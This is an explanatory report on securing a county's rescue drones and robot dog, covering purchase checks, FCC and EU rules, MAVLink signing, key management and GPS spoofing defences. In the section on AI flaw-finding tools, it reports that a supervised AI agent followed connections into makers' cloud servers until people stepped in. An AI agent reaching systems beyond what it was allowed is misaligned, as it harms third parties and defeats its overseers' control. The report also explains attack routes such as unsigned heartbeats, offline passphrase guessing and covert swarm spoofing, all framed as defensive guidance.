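The maker's record is the last thing to check. A good maker publishes an address for reporting flaws, announces which version contains each repair, and gives the date when updates will end. The maker of the exoskeleton told the researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The researchers then decided not to request official identifiers for any of the flaws in the study, so a buyer would not find those flaws in the official lists.

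DJI responded best of the three companies. It released updates for the Romo and paid a reward, though some faults were still open. Unitree repaired its servers but left owners of the G1 EDU without a confirmed version to install. INCIBE knew of no fix from Ghost Robotics. One case per company is more informative than a sales brochure, but it is still thin evidence.

### Checking the county's three robots

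In the invented county, a technician runs the seven checks on both drones and the robot dog. Each check takes about 20 minutes, so all 21 take about seven hours.

| Check | County's drone | Borrowed drone | Robot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default passwords | Changed at purchase | Neighbour's password | Factory Wi-Fi password |
| Wireless setup | Needs a button press on the drone | Needs a button press on the drone | Accepts an unknown phone |
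| Administration page | None | None | Opens without a login |
| Cloud account | County's | Neighbour's | Works with the internet off |
| Software between parts | Nothing visible on Wi-Fi | Nothing visible on Wi-Fi | Topics visible on Wi-Fi |
| Updates | Signed and current | Signed, one version behind | Maker does not answer |
| Maker's record | Repairs listed by version | Repairs listed by version | No address for reports |

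The borrowed drone needs a new password, a call to the neighbour and one update, which together take about an hour. The robot dog passes only the cloud check. The technician can change its Wi-Fi password and keep all other devices off its network, which makes the open administration page and the visible topics much harder to reach, but she cannot make the manufacturer sign its updates or reply to emails.

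The county already owns the robot dog and has nothing else to send into a building that may collapse, so it keeps the dog for that job and does not walk it through the shelter. If it were still choosing between this dog and another, it should buy the other, because only the maker can add a missing signature check, whereas an owner can change a bad password in a minute.

### AI tools that find flaws

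Robot makers could once rely on few people knowing how to examine a robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether that still holds. They gave an AI agent called CAI the names of three consumer robots: a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Under human supervision, the agent looked for the robots' connections, searched them for weaknesses and tried out many of those it found.

The agent helped find 38 flaws in about 7 hours of working time, and the researchers rated 30 of them critical or high severity. They estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours. Three copies of the agent running in parallel could have finished in about 3 hours.

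The comparison has weak points. The researchers work for or with Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and they describe the times as approximate. They write in the abstract that finding these flaws would once have taken months, which seems inconsistent with their estimate of 33 hours. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours and got similar results. Two of the exoskeleton's flaws were found by reading its code, and nobody confirmed them with a working attack. The supervisors were robot security specialists, so the study does not show that a beginner would do as well.

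Even so, the direction matches Forescout's results on networking software, and AI agents have improved since March. The county should assume that someone will soon search any robot it buys for flaws, however obscure the model. How quickly the maker fixes flaws therefore matters more than how many are known at purchase. The checks are also worth repeating every year, because a robot that passed last spring may have a published flaw by now.

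Defenders can use the same tools. The researchers recommend that makers run such tests before a product goes on sale, and a buyer can ask to see the results. A county that wants to test its own robot needs a written agreement with the maker, because the agent follows any connection it finds. In the study, supervisors had to step in when the tests reached the makers' cloud servers.

### Choosing by country of origin

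American buyers also have to consider where a robot comes from. Almost any device with a radio needs Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorisation before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies judge an unacceptable risk, and new models on the list cannot get authorisation.

Until December 2025, the FCC's list named only companies with links to China or Russia. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), the agency then added every foreign-made drone, along with critical parts such as batteries, motors and controllers. The law firm Wiley's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) explains that the Chinese makers DJI and Autel would stay on the list even if they moved production to America. On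 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added foreign-made ground robots, including four-legged ones. The rule names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that most people understand it to target China.

The government gave a security reason and an industrial one. It said foreign drones "could enable persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations", and that a maker could disable them through a software update. It also wants American factories that can supply drones and their parts in wartime. A county that accepts the industrial reason still can't use it to judge whether a particular drone is secure.

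The public evidence on ground robots consists of three reports by researchers, covering UniPwn, the Go1 flaw, and access to thousands of household robots (apparently the Romo case). According to The Hacker News, the FCC's documents cite no confirmed campaign of attacks on robots in use.

The best argument for the rule is a case involving foreign power inverters, which the FCC added on the same day. According to the supporting papers, a foreign manufacturer remotely disabled inverters after a dispute with an American distributor. None of the checks above would have prevented that, because passwords and signed updates keep out strangers but not the manufacturer.

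DJI sued in February 2026, arguing that the FCC had unfairly limited its American business. In a separate case, about a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military, an appeals court told a lower court in August to reconsider DJI's place on the list. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) quotes the judges as finding "no publicly stated rationale" for the view that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The judges also faulted the lower court for relying only on unclassified material. The government may therefore have classified evidence, but a county has no way to find out whether it does.

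Some critics suspect protectionism. Digital Camera World's *DJI drone ban*, an opinion piece from November 2026, reports seeing no evidence of a security risk and says Washington wants American makers to succeed. The Pentagon has not changed its position. It opposed requests from DJI and Autel for the FCC to reconsider its ban, according to Cole (2026) in *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*.

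The rule has so far affected rescue teams less than first seemed likely. They can still fly the drones they own, and shops can still sell models that the FCC authorised earlier. The rule could have stopped security updates for those models, which DroneDJ called a serious problem for public safety agencies. The FCC has since allowed updates for DJI, Autel and certain other devices until at least 1 January 2029 (DroneDJ, 2026). It gave ground robots the same period on the day it listed them.

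Repairs may be harder because parts could be difficult to get, according to TV Technology's *FCC Removes More Drones from Covered List of Banned Products* (2026). Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that makers must also build an authorised model exactly as the FCC approved it, except for changes a waiver allows. Docks also count as critical parts, which matters to cities that launch drones from rooftops.

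The date in 2029 should affect what a county buys now. Suppose it buys an authorised DJI drone in March 2027 and plans to fly it for five years. Updates are certain for only the first 22 months. Unless the FCC extends the period, the drone may go without security fixes for the remaining 38 months, so a fair price comparison should count on less than two years of assured security updates.

Sales of existing models could also end. On 17 July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop the import and marketing of drones it had already authorised from nine companies. The proposal would not ground drones people already own, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* reports that DJI called the proposal a "total reversal". Most models were still on sale in November.

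Buyers can still choose some approved foreign models. Drones that are on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list or meet the government's Buy American standard are exempt until 1 January 2028. Other makers can apply for individual approval if they commit to producing in the United States. The FCC announced nine such exemptions for drones, robots and inverters on 30 October. They apply only to specific models, and a maker that breaks its production plan can lose them, according to National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters*.

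The rule leaves out most of what the seven checks cover. A robot counts as domestic based on where it is assembled and where its parts come from, whether or not its administration page requires a password. The Vision 60, made by an American company, had no login. The rule can even work against security, because a foreign maker may keep selling an old robot with weak Bluetooth hardware but needs a new authorisation or a waiver to sell the same robot with better hardware. The individual approvals, however, do include a security review of the product.

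A county buying now should choose from the permitted models, because their updates and spare parts are more certain, and run all seven checks on each one delivered. If it already owns DJI drones, it can keep them updated and fly them offline, saving pictures to an encrypted card where the drone allows it. This addresses much of the concern about data reaching the maker. It does not protect against a malicious update, so the technician should install each update on one drone first and fly it for a few days. Separate purchasing rules may apply to federal grant money.

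### What Europe will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, instead sets security requirements for products with software in them, wherever their makers are based. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

From that date a maker may not sell a product with known flaws that an attacker could exploit. It must ship the product with secure settings, give people a way to report flaws, and supply security updates for a stated period, normally at least five years. These duties closely match several of the seven checks, including those on default passwords and the maker's record. But makers can assess most products themselves, so a European mark on a robot will often be based on the maker's own assessment.

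A robot that goes on the market before December 2027 has to meet the act's main requirements only if the maker later changes it substantially, although the reporting duty already covers it. A European fire service could therefore buy a robot in the summer of 2027 that meets none of those requirements. The act also exempts products with an aviation safety certificate and those made only for defence, so it may not cover some larger drones.

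Buyers can close the gap by requiring the 2027 standard in their tenders now, along with a named end date for updates and a refund if the maker stops supplying them early. An American county can ask for the same terms, since any maker that plans to sell in Europe after 2027 will have to prepare the paperwork anyway. A maker's refusal to name an end date is a sign that it won't commit to supplying updates.

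## Protecting the link between operator and robot

Even a robot with a strong password and current software receives its commands by radio, and anyone in range can pick up that signal or transmit on the same frequency. If the control link is unprotected, an outsider can listen to it, record and replay a genuine command, send their own commands, or cut the link.

| Attack | Example from the flood | Protection | What remains possible |
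|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | A stranger watches the drone's video of a family on a roof | Encryption | Replay and jamming |
| Replay | Someone records "land now" at nine and sends it again at two | A counter or timestamp that the signature covers | Listening and jamming |
| Inserted commands | A second controller sends the drone a new route | Message signing | Listening and jamming |
| Cutting off | A transmitter drowns out the pilot | Frequency hopping, a second link | Jamming that covers every channel and both links |

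Encryption alone does not stop a replay, because an attacker can retransmit a recorded command without being able to read it. Adding a timestamp to each command stops replays only if the signature covers the timestamp. Otherwise, the attacker can put a new time on the old command.

Weak encryption may not even stop an attacker from listening in. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a drone whose Wi-Fi used WEP, an old encryption scheme that is easy to break. The researchers got between the operator and the drone and showed that an attacker could send the drone commands.

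### Why encryption does not stop jamming

Encryption and signatures don't protect the link against jamming. A receiver has to pick up a message before it can decrypt it or check its signature, and a jammed message arrives damaged or not at all.

Small drones mostly use the 2.4 and 5 GHz bands, which they share with Wi-Fi. According to Sharifi and colleagues, even a jammer of moderate power can cut the link between operator and drone. Ordinary use of several hundred phones at an evacuation centre might also crowd these bands.

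Frequency hopping is the usual defense against jamming. The controller and the drone switch channels many times a second, following the same sequence. A jammer that covers five of 50 channels blocks about one transmission in ten, so the drone still receives most of the pilot's commands. The survey rates hopping as well suited to small drones because it needs little computing power or extra hardware. However, a powerful jammer can cover the whole band, and adaptive jammers can detect the hopping pattern and follow it. Of the other defenses, transmitting at higher power drains the battery, and the antenna arrays that can filter out a jammer are too bulky for a small drone.

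A second link helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists direct radio, mobile networks, Wi-Fi, mesh networks between drones, and satellite as options. Two radios on 2.4 GHz can fail together, and a mobile backup is useless if a flood has disabled the masts.

Mobile networks are also less reliable in the air than on the ground, because their antennas point slightly downwards. Huang and Rao (2025) built a fixed-wing drone with a mobile modem and a 5.8 GHz radio, and report in *AQUILA* that signal quality can swing by nearly 20 decibels in flight. When bandwidth drops, the drone's video can crowd out the pilot's commands. The drone's software therefore sends commands first and reserves about 15 kilobits per second for them. A county should ask whether its drones do the same, since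 this failure can happen without an attack.

Each extra link also gives attackers another way in. Huang and Rao shorten dropouts by letting the drone reconnect with saved keys, and an attacker could replay the first data sent that way. They rely on MAVLink, the protocol that carries the drone's commands, to discard the replayed data by its sequence number and timestamp. But the sequence number restarts after 256 messages, and the timestamp that MAVLink checks is part of its optional signature, so their defence seems to need signing switched on.

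Jamming can also be the first step in taking over a drone. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers breaking the pairing between drone and controller and then connecting their own controller. Both drones in the county's flood response pair only after someone presses a button on the drone, which makes this attack much harder in flight. A robot's fallback should determine what it does once every link has failed.

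### How MAVLink 2 signs a message

ArduPilot and PX4, the two main open-source autopilots, both use MAVLink (Micro Air Vehicle Link) to communicate. Many ready-made consumer drones use their makers' own systems, so a buyer has to ask the maker how its system signs messages and rejects replayed ones. This example assumes that both drones use MAVLink.

MAVLink version 1 has no authentication, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026). Version 2 offers signing, but the operator has to turn it on. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that without signing, anyone who can send the drone messages can change its route, start or stop its motors, or make it crash. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) lists PX4's lack of authentication by default as a flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. CISA had recorded no exploitation when the flaw was published in March, according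 to the flaw database GCVE (2026).

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* sets out the procedure. The drone and the controller hold the same 32-byte secret key. The sender puts the key in front of the message and runs everything through SHA-256, a function that gives a completely different result if any part of the input changes:

code = first 48 bits of SHA-256 (key + header + contents + checksum + link number + timestamp)

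The sender then adds 13 bytes to the message: one for the link number, six for the timestamp and six for the code. The receiver does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the codes differ.

The timestamp counts in steps of 10 microseconds from 1 January 2015 and must increase with every message. The receiver stores the latest timestamp from each sender on each link and rejects anything older. If it has no earlier timestamp, it rejects messages more than a minute behind its own clock. The records are separate for each link because a message over fast Wi-Fi can overtake one sent earlier over a slow radio. The "land now" command recorded at nine therefore fails at two, and an attacker who changes its timestamp needs a new code.

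Signing adds 13 bytes to the end of each message but doesn't encrypt it, so the drone's position, its route and the pilot's commands go out in readable form. To hide them, the county has to encrypt the underlying link with an encrypted radio or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel between two devices. PX4's guide treats signing as optional if that layer also provides authentication. The SiK telemetry radios that many MAVLink drones use offer 128-bit encryption, but every radio on the network shares one unchanging key. Video usually needs its own encryption, because signing protects only MAVLink messages.

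### Guessing the code, and easier ways past it

A 48-bit code has 2⁴⁸ possible values, about 281 trillion. An attacker who tries 1,000 codes a second with a forged command would need about 4,500 years on average to find the right one. During a half-hour flight, the chance of success is about one in 156 million.

That calculation assumes a random key, but MAVLink also allows a key made from a typed phrase. An attacker who has recorded one signed message can test phrases against it without sending the drone anything. At a million phrases a second, testing ten million common ones takes ten seconds. The county should therefore let the software generate the key.

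PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists messages that the autopilot accepts unsigned even when signing is on, including the "heartbeat" that announces a device's presence. A forged heartbeat can make a nonexistent drone appear on the pilot's screen. The *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises treating a heartbeat only as a sign that a device is active, never as proof that it may give commands. PX4's developers say that experts reviewed the signing design when it was drafted, but that nobody has audited PX4's code for it.

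Replay protection is weaker just after a restart. PX4 saves its clock when someone sets the key or shuts the drone down properly, but most crews pull the battery instead. The drone may then start with an old time and might accept a recording of old messages until a genuine signed message or satellite time corrects its clock. The crew should connect the controller and wait for satellite time before starting the motors. Using a new key for each deployment makes recordings from earlier deployments useless. *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol* describes a way to exploit the time check with false satellite signals, without knowing the key.

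Someone holding the drone can get past signing. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* explains that a USB connection works without the key, so that owners who lose the key can still get into the drone. PX4 checks messages over USB, but it keeps the key on a memory card that anyone can remove and read. If a drone goes down in the flood and nobody recovers it, the county has to assume that its key is compromised.

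### Getting the right keys to the right people

Signing works only while every device that needs the key has it and nobody else does. This is hard to ensure during the flood, when three agencies may arrive in one afternoon, the internet may be down, and a pilot may drop a controller in the water or leave it on a wall.

The county should set the first key indoors, over a cable. A PX4 drone without a key accepts one from anybody on any link, so a stranger could install a key and lock the county out until someone deletes the key file from the memory card. To check that signing works, a technician connects a laptop without the key and tries to change a harmless setting, which the drone should reject.

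Sharing one key among all robots and controllers is the simplest arrangement but also the riskiest, because anyone with the key can send messages as any device. A volunteer who needs to fly one drone can command them all, and, as with the shared tablet login, the log can't show who sent a command. If a controller goes missing, every drone has to land before its key can be changed, because PX4 doesn't accept a key change while the motors are armed. Until then, whoever finds the controller can fly the drones or change the key on any that are on the ground.

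If each team has its own key, a lost controller exposes only one robot. Visiting agencies can keep their own keys without merging systems. But when pilots swap robots, the new pilot's controller needs the other team's key. The standard MAVLink libraries also support only one key per link, so a controller for several teams needs a separate connection to each.

The command post may not need a signing key. ArduPilot's signing leaves position and status reports readable, so a laptop without the key can show where a drone is but can't fly it. The laptop also can't detect forged position reports, so if staff use it to keep drones away from a rescue helicopter, it should have the keys and the same physical protection as a controller.

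The county can give each device its own identity with a certificate, a small file that ties the device's name to its cryptographic key and is signed by an authority the county trusts. A robot can check the signature without internet access because it already holds the authority's public key.

Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, built such a system for the Portuguese army. Before deployment, a technician gathers all the devices in one secure place and installs their certificates. The commander then signs a separate permission for each connection, stating which controller may do what with which robot, and until when. If a controller is lost, the commander sends a signed list that cancels it. Each robot that receives the list closes its connection to the lost controller and passes the list on. Small programs at both ends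 wrap the MAVLink messages, so the autopilot needs no changes.

The commander can also transfer a robot between pilots by radio. Cancelling one pilot and connecting another took about 0.3 seconds when every link used Wi-Fi, and 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when a slow tactical radio linked the commander to the controllers. These times exclude the time the commander takes to press the buttons. The test used four Windows computers to simulate the commander, controllers and robot, so it is weak evidence of how the transfer would work with a wet drone at the edge of its range.

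This invented example compares the work of installing keys and certificates for three robots and three controllers. It assumes that the robot dog accepts keys the same way the drones do, and that installing a key by cable takes five minutes and a certificate ten.

| Task | One shared key | A key for each team | Short-lived certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare six devices | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Half a day to build the system, then an hour |
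| Admit a visiting agency | Hand over control of every robot | Nothing, it keeps its own keys | 10 minutes for each device |
| Give a pilot another team's robot | Nothing | 5 minutes with a cable | Seconds, by radio |
| Replace a lost controller | 30 minutes, every robot grounded | 10 minutes, one robot grounded | 15 minutes, one robot without a pilot |
| Trace a command | To anyone with the key | To a team | To a device |

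Per-team keys take no longer to install than a shared key and cut the impact of a loss by two thirds, so this county should use them. Certificates would probably be worth the work for a state rescue organisation that lends dozens of robots to many agencies, but running them requires a trained person on every shift. Rebolo and colleagues' system also depends on a single commander's computer, which they want to change.

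If a controller's certificate lasts 12 hours, a lost controller stops working by the next shift even if the robot never receives the cancellation. But a genuine controller also stops working if it can't renew its certificate, so the certificate should last longer than the longest network outage the county expects. Robots also need roughly correct clocks, or they may reject a valid certificate.

Whichever arrangement the county chooses, the command post should keep a spare controller for each drone in a sealed box, with the drone's key already installed. If the pilot loses the first controller, a colleague can land the drone with the spare and then change the key. The box should also hold a printed copy of each key, so that nobody needs the internet to replace a key.

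### Impostors in a team of robots

Some robots cooperate without a pilot for each one. They may divide up a search area based on each other's reported positions, or combine their reports on whether a road is passable. An attacker can disrupt this cooperation by inventing extra robots, without taking over any real ones. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. If three real robots report a road as passable and one intruder invents ten that report it as flooded, a simple majority vote will classify the road as flooded.

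The direct defence is to give each robot its own key or certificate, which an invented robot won't have. A single shared key doesn't work against this attack, because an attacker who steals one controller can sign messages as any number of robots. But keys are hard to manage when robots join and leave during a mission, so a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for a check based on the radio signal.

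*Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) is based on the fact that a Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver along several paths, some direct and some reflected off walls. Together, the paths form a pattern that depends on the sender's location. If an attacker uses one radio to impersonate ten robots, all ten share the same pattern, whatever names and positions they report.

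Measuring the direction a signal comes from normally takes a large antenna array. The MIT team instead had a robot with two ordinary antennas make small movements, such as turning on the spot, and combined the readings. Comparing the two antennas' readings cancels out changes in the sender's power, so an attacker can't create a new pattern by varying it.

The software then gives every robot a confidence value between 0 and 1. The value falls if the robot's signal doesn't come from the direction of its reported position, or if another robot has the same pattern. The team can use the value as a weight or reject every robot below a threshold. In the road example, suppose the three real robots score 0.9 each and the ten invented ones 0.1 each. The real robots win the weighted vote by 2.7 to 1.0. With 30 invented robots, the intruder wins again, by 3.0 to 2.7, so rejecting robots below a threshold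 is safer for a yes-or-no decision.

The researchers tested the method indoors with two four-rotor drones and ten ground robots. It detected more than 96 per cent of the fake robots. Even when over three quarters of the robots on the network were fake, the drones settled an average of 3 centimetres from their ideal positions. At a 96 per cent detection rate, an attacker with ten fake robots has about a one in three chance that at least one goes undetected, if misses are independent.

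The method also assumes that each attacker has a single antenna and that the measuring robots are honest. It wouldn't detect a genuine robot that has been compromised, since that robot transmits from its reported location. The tests were indoors, so it is unclear how well the patterns hold up over open floodwater, where there may be fewer reflections to distinguish one sender from another.

*Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints* (2025) identifies a drone by combining its radio signal with the flight data it reports, such as how it tilts and turns. Collecting the data for a sample took 600 milliseconds and checking it took about 15. That is fast enough to verify a drone when it joins a team, but too slow to check every command.

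The flood response uses two drones and one robot dog. Each has its own pilot, and none acts on another's reports. The county should keep this arrangement, and have a person compare the reports, until it has robots with separate identities.

### What protection costs in delay, battery and range

The calculations take very little time. In the Portuguese tests, each message needed 1 to 3 milliseconds of processing, on a Wi-Fi link where a message and its reply took 5.5 milliseconds. Small chips are also fast enough. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) reports that a 240 MHz processor took 1.6 milliseconds to encrypt 256 bytes and 3.5 to check a public-key signature. Together, these take about a tenth of the 50-millisecond delay that can make a legged robot miss a stair.

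Lighter ciphers save little time in practice. *Multi-Layer AI Sensor System for Real-Time GPS Spoofing Detection*, from January 2026, reports that the light cipher PRESENT-128 took about 0.83 milliseconds, roughly half as long as the standard AES-128. A pilot won't notice a saving of under a millisecond, and cryptographers have examined AES far more closely, so a buyer has no reason to choose the lighter cipher for speed.

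The extra data that signing adds matters more. MAVLink adds 13 bytes to each signed message, so 50 messages a second add 5.2 kilobits per second. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives speeds of 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second for common telemetry radios, so signing uses 27 per cent of the slowest setting and 2 per cent of the fastest. The army system adds 25 bytes to each message, which at the same rate would take about half the slowest link. Its designers found that full flight data, at about 32 kilobits per second, was too much for the tactical radio, so they kept it on Wi-Fi.

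Signing messages can reduce range because it takes up link capacity, which may force a crew to use a faster radio setting, and radios generally reach further at lower speeds. A crew at the edge of its range should leave signing on and send routine status reports less often. On the slowest setting, cutting 50 messages a second to 20 reduces the share of capacity used by signing from 27 to 11 per cent.

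How much battery the protection uses depends on whether the drone needs extra hardware. *TBRD* (2025), a design for authenticating the identity signals that drones broadcast, uses hash-based codes like MAVLink's because they take less power than public-key signatures. On an autopilot that already supports signing, the extra drain is probably too small to notice next to the power the motors use. Heavier encryption may need a second computer on board, as in Huang and Rao's drone. If hovering takes 200 watts and that computer takes 5 (also invented figures), a 30-minute flight loses about 44 seconds, before counting the computer's weight. A crew can measure the loss before the season by hovering with the protection on and then off.

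## Detecting and surviving false satellite positions

Signed commands keep a stranger from flying a drone through its control link, but a drone with a false position will still fly to the wrong place. Most drones use satellite positioning to hover, follow mapping routes and fly home, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate the civilian signals. The crew needs a second way to tell where the drone is, and a rehearsed response for when it disagrees with the satellite position.

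### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code, the time, and data about its own orbit. The receiver holds a copy of the code and measures how late the satellite's version arrives. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite. That distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three such spheres meet at two points, and usually only one is near the ground.

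The receiver's clock is cheap, however, and a clock that is one microsecond out makes every distance wrong by 300 metres:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × receiver's clock error

The error in the receiver's clock is the same for every satellite, so with a fourth satellite the receiver can calculate that error along with its latitude, longitude and height.

Governments publish the codes and message formats of civilian satellite navigation signals so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. Civilian GPS signals contain nothing that proves where they came from, and they are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, points out that the radios and software for producing false signals are cheap and easy to get. An attacker doesn't need to send false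 data, because changing the signals' delays is enough to make the receiver calculate different distances.

### What the operator sees

When someone jams the signal, the receiver loses satellites and the drone normally warns the pilot. A drone that can no longer hold its position drifts with the wind. The US Department of the Interior's wildland fire bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) warns that crews may also lose geofencing (the limits that keep a drone inside an area), automatic return, obstacle avoidance and mapping. Jamming brought down 46 drones at a show in Hong Kong, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026).

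Spoofing may produce no warning, and the controller can show plenty of satellites and a steady position while the drone moves somewhere else. A crude attempt makes the position jump, which a crew will probably notice, but a careful one starts from the true position and shifts it slowly. Attackers can also jam the real satellite signals first and then supply false ones, so a crew should be suspicious of a position that comes back after a dropout.

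False positions recorded on a mapping flight can do harm long after the drone lands. If every position is shifted by 20 metres, the software may still join the photographs into a good-looking map but put it in the wrong place. A damage model that relies on known building outlines could then label the house next to a destroyed one as destroyed.

None of these signs proves an attack. Masson (2026), in *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations*, written for the European aviation safety agency EASA, lists other possible causes: reflections off buildings, badly shielded equipment, solar activity, and jammers that lorry drivers use to hide their vehicles from tracking. The FAA counted an average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference*, but most interference occurs in and around conflict zones. The Department of the Interior describes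 malicious interference as rare in the continental United States. The county can keep its likelihood score for an attack low and still prepare, because the crew's first steps are the same whatever the cause.

### Taking over a drone with false signals

In June 2012 a University of Texas team under Todd Humphreys showed that false GPS signals could take over a civilian drone in flight. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an announcement from the university's WNCG research group, describes an $80,000 drone hovering at 50 feet, with the transmitter about half a mile away. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Drone Hack* that the signals made the receiver report that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it towards the ground to correct the error.

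Kerns and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, worked out the theory behind such tests. They count a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually control the drone's own estimates of its position and speed. Steering the captured drone is harder to do directly, because the attacker controls only these estimates and has to predict how the autopilot will react to them. They also distinguish overt attacks from covert ones, in which the attacker tries to avoid detection, and conclude that a drone could end up far from its planned route without raising an alarm.

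Ten years after the Texas test, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, tried to steer popular DJI and Autel drones using only false GPS signals. They built a generator that let an operator change the signals in real time with a keyboard or joystick, and tested it over the air in a controlled chamber. The drones were still vulnerable, but taking complete control required careful, continuous adjustment of the signals. These drones also navigate with cameras and other sensors, whose data can conflict with the false position.

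A chamber test can't show how well the method works on a moving drone in the wind. For the county, the more realistic danger is probably a drone that crashes or wanders, since causing that doesn't require precise steering.

#### Moving a whole group of drones

A group of drones seems easier to protect than a single one because the drones can compare their positions. If one transmitter imitates all the satellites, every receiver in range calculates nearly the same position, so drones that are 50 metres apart appear to be in almost the same place. Researchers have proposed this comparison as a defence.

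Tibaldo and colleagues found a way round this defence. Their system uses at least four synchronised transmitters, each imitating a different satellite, so each drone receives the signals with slightly different delays, as it would from real satellites. The drones' positions all shift together and the formation looks normal. In a hardware test with two receivers about 10 metres apart and a kilometre from the centre of the target area, the calculated distance between them was off by 0.97 metres on average, small enough to pass for ordinary error. The researchers tested larger groups only in simulation. The attack also needs transmitters in the air and clocks that agree to within nanoseconds, so a county is an unlikely target.

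*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) explains why drones can't detect a false shift shared by the whole swarm by comparing their positions with one another. If every reported position moves 10 metres east, the distances between them stay the same. In the paper's simulations, one existing check flagged a steady shared drift only 1.7 per cent of the time, less than its 5 per cent rate of false alarms. The drones need at least one outside reference, such as a landmark or a radio beacon at a known place. With outside references on some of the drones, the software recovered the positions of the others to a median error of 0.39 metres after a false drift of about 10 metres.

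A second study, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026), uses the raw signals to detect spoofing. A real satellite is so far away that its signal arrives as an almost flat wave, while the wave from a nearby transmitter is curved. The curve adds about *q*²/2*d* to the signal's path to a drone at distance *q* from the centre of the group, where *d* is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, that is 45² / 10,000, or about 20 centimetres. The attacker can delay the whole signal but can't remove the curve.

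In straight flight, sixteen simulated drones detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second periods. The countermeasure that Tibaldo and colleagues had proposed detected it in at most 5 per cent. When the drones turned in formation and had precise receivers, they detected it every time. Two drones would do much worse, because the curve is visible only across a wide group.

An attacker may need to mislead only one drone. Yao and colleagues simulated groups in which each drone steers by its neighbours' reported positions. Shifting one drone's GPS position by 5 or 10 metres could make other drones swerve to keep formation and hit an obstacle or each other. Their better search tool found such a weakness in 60.2 per cent of cases for one steering method and 86.5 per cent for another. Many defences for single drones ignore shifts under 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors can be that large.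 The county's drones don't steer by each other's reports, so they don't face this danger.

### What each defence misses

| Defence | What it compares | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | Satellite position with the drone's measured acceleration and turning | A slow drift |
| Camera movement | Satellite movement with the movement of the ground in the picture | Darkness, smoke, open water, or a drift slower than the camera's own error |
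| Map matching | The picture with a map of known places | A landscape that the flood has changed |
| Several antennas or receivers | The positions or signal directions at each one | Several synchronised transmitters, or antennas too close together |
| Signed satellite data | The data with a code from the satellite operator | Genuine data sent again with altered timing |

Almost every drone has motion sensors, which the autopilot uses to predict the next position. It rejects a satellite reading that is too far from the prediction. But small sensor errors build up, so the autopilot keeps correcting its prediction with the satellite readings. If false readings drift slowly, the prediction drifts with them. In Park and Yoo's first study, ArduPilot's built-in check missed drifts of 2 to 20 centimetres a second.

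On recorded flight data, a more sensitive test caught all 20 simulated attacks at each speed, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal runs. A crew that gets a false alarm every tenth flight will probably stop paying attention to the alarms. The alarm also doesn't give the drone its true position.

Sudden manoeuvres make the motion sensors more useful for detecting false signals. In *SemperFi*, Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues designed a receiver for drones that fly unpredictable patterns of under 100 metres. If an attacker doesn't anticipate a turn, the false signals disagree with the sensors, and the receiver searches for the real satellite signals beneath them. It recovered the true position in 0.54 seconds. This works less well against several synchronised transmitters, because the signal delays then change to match each drone's movement without the attacker having to track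 it.

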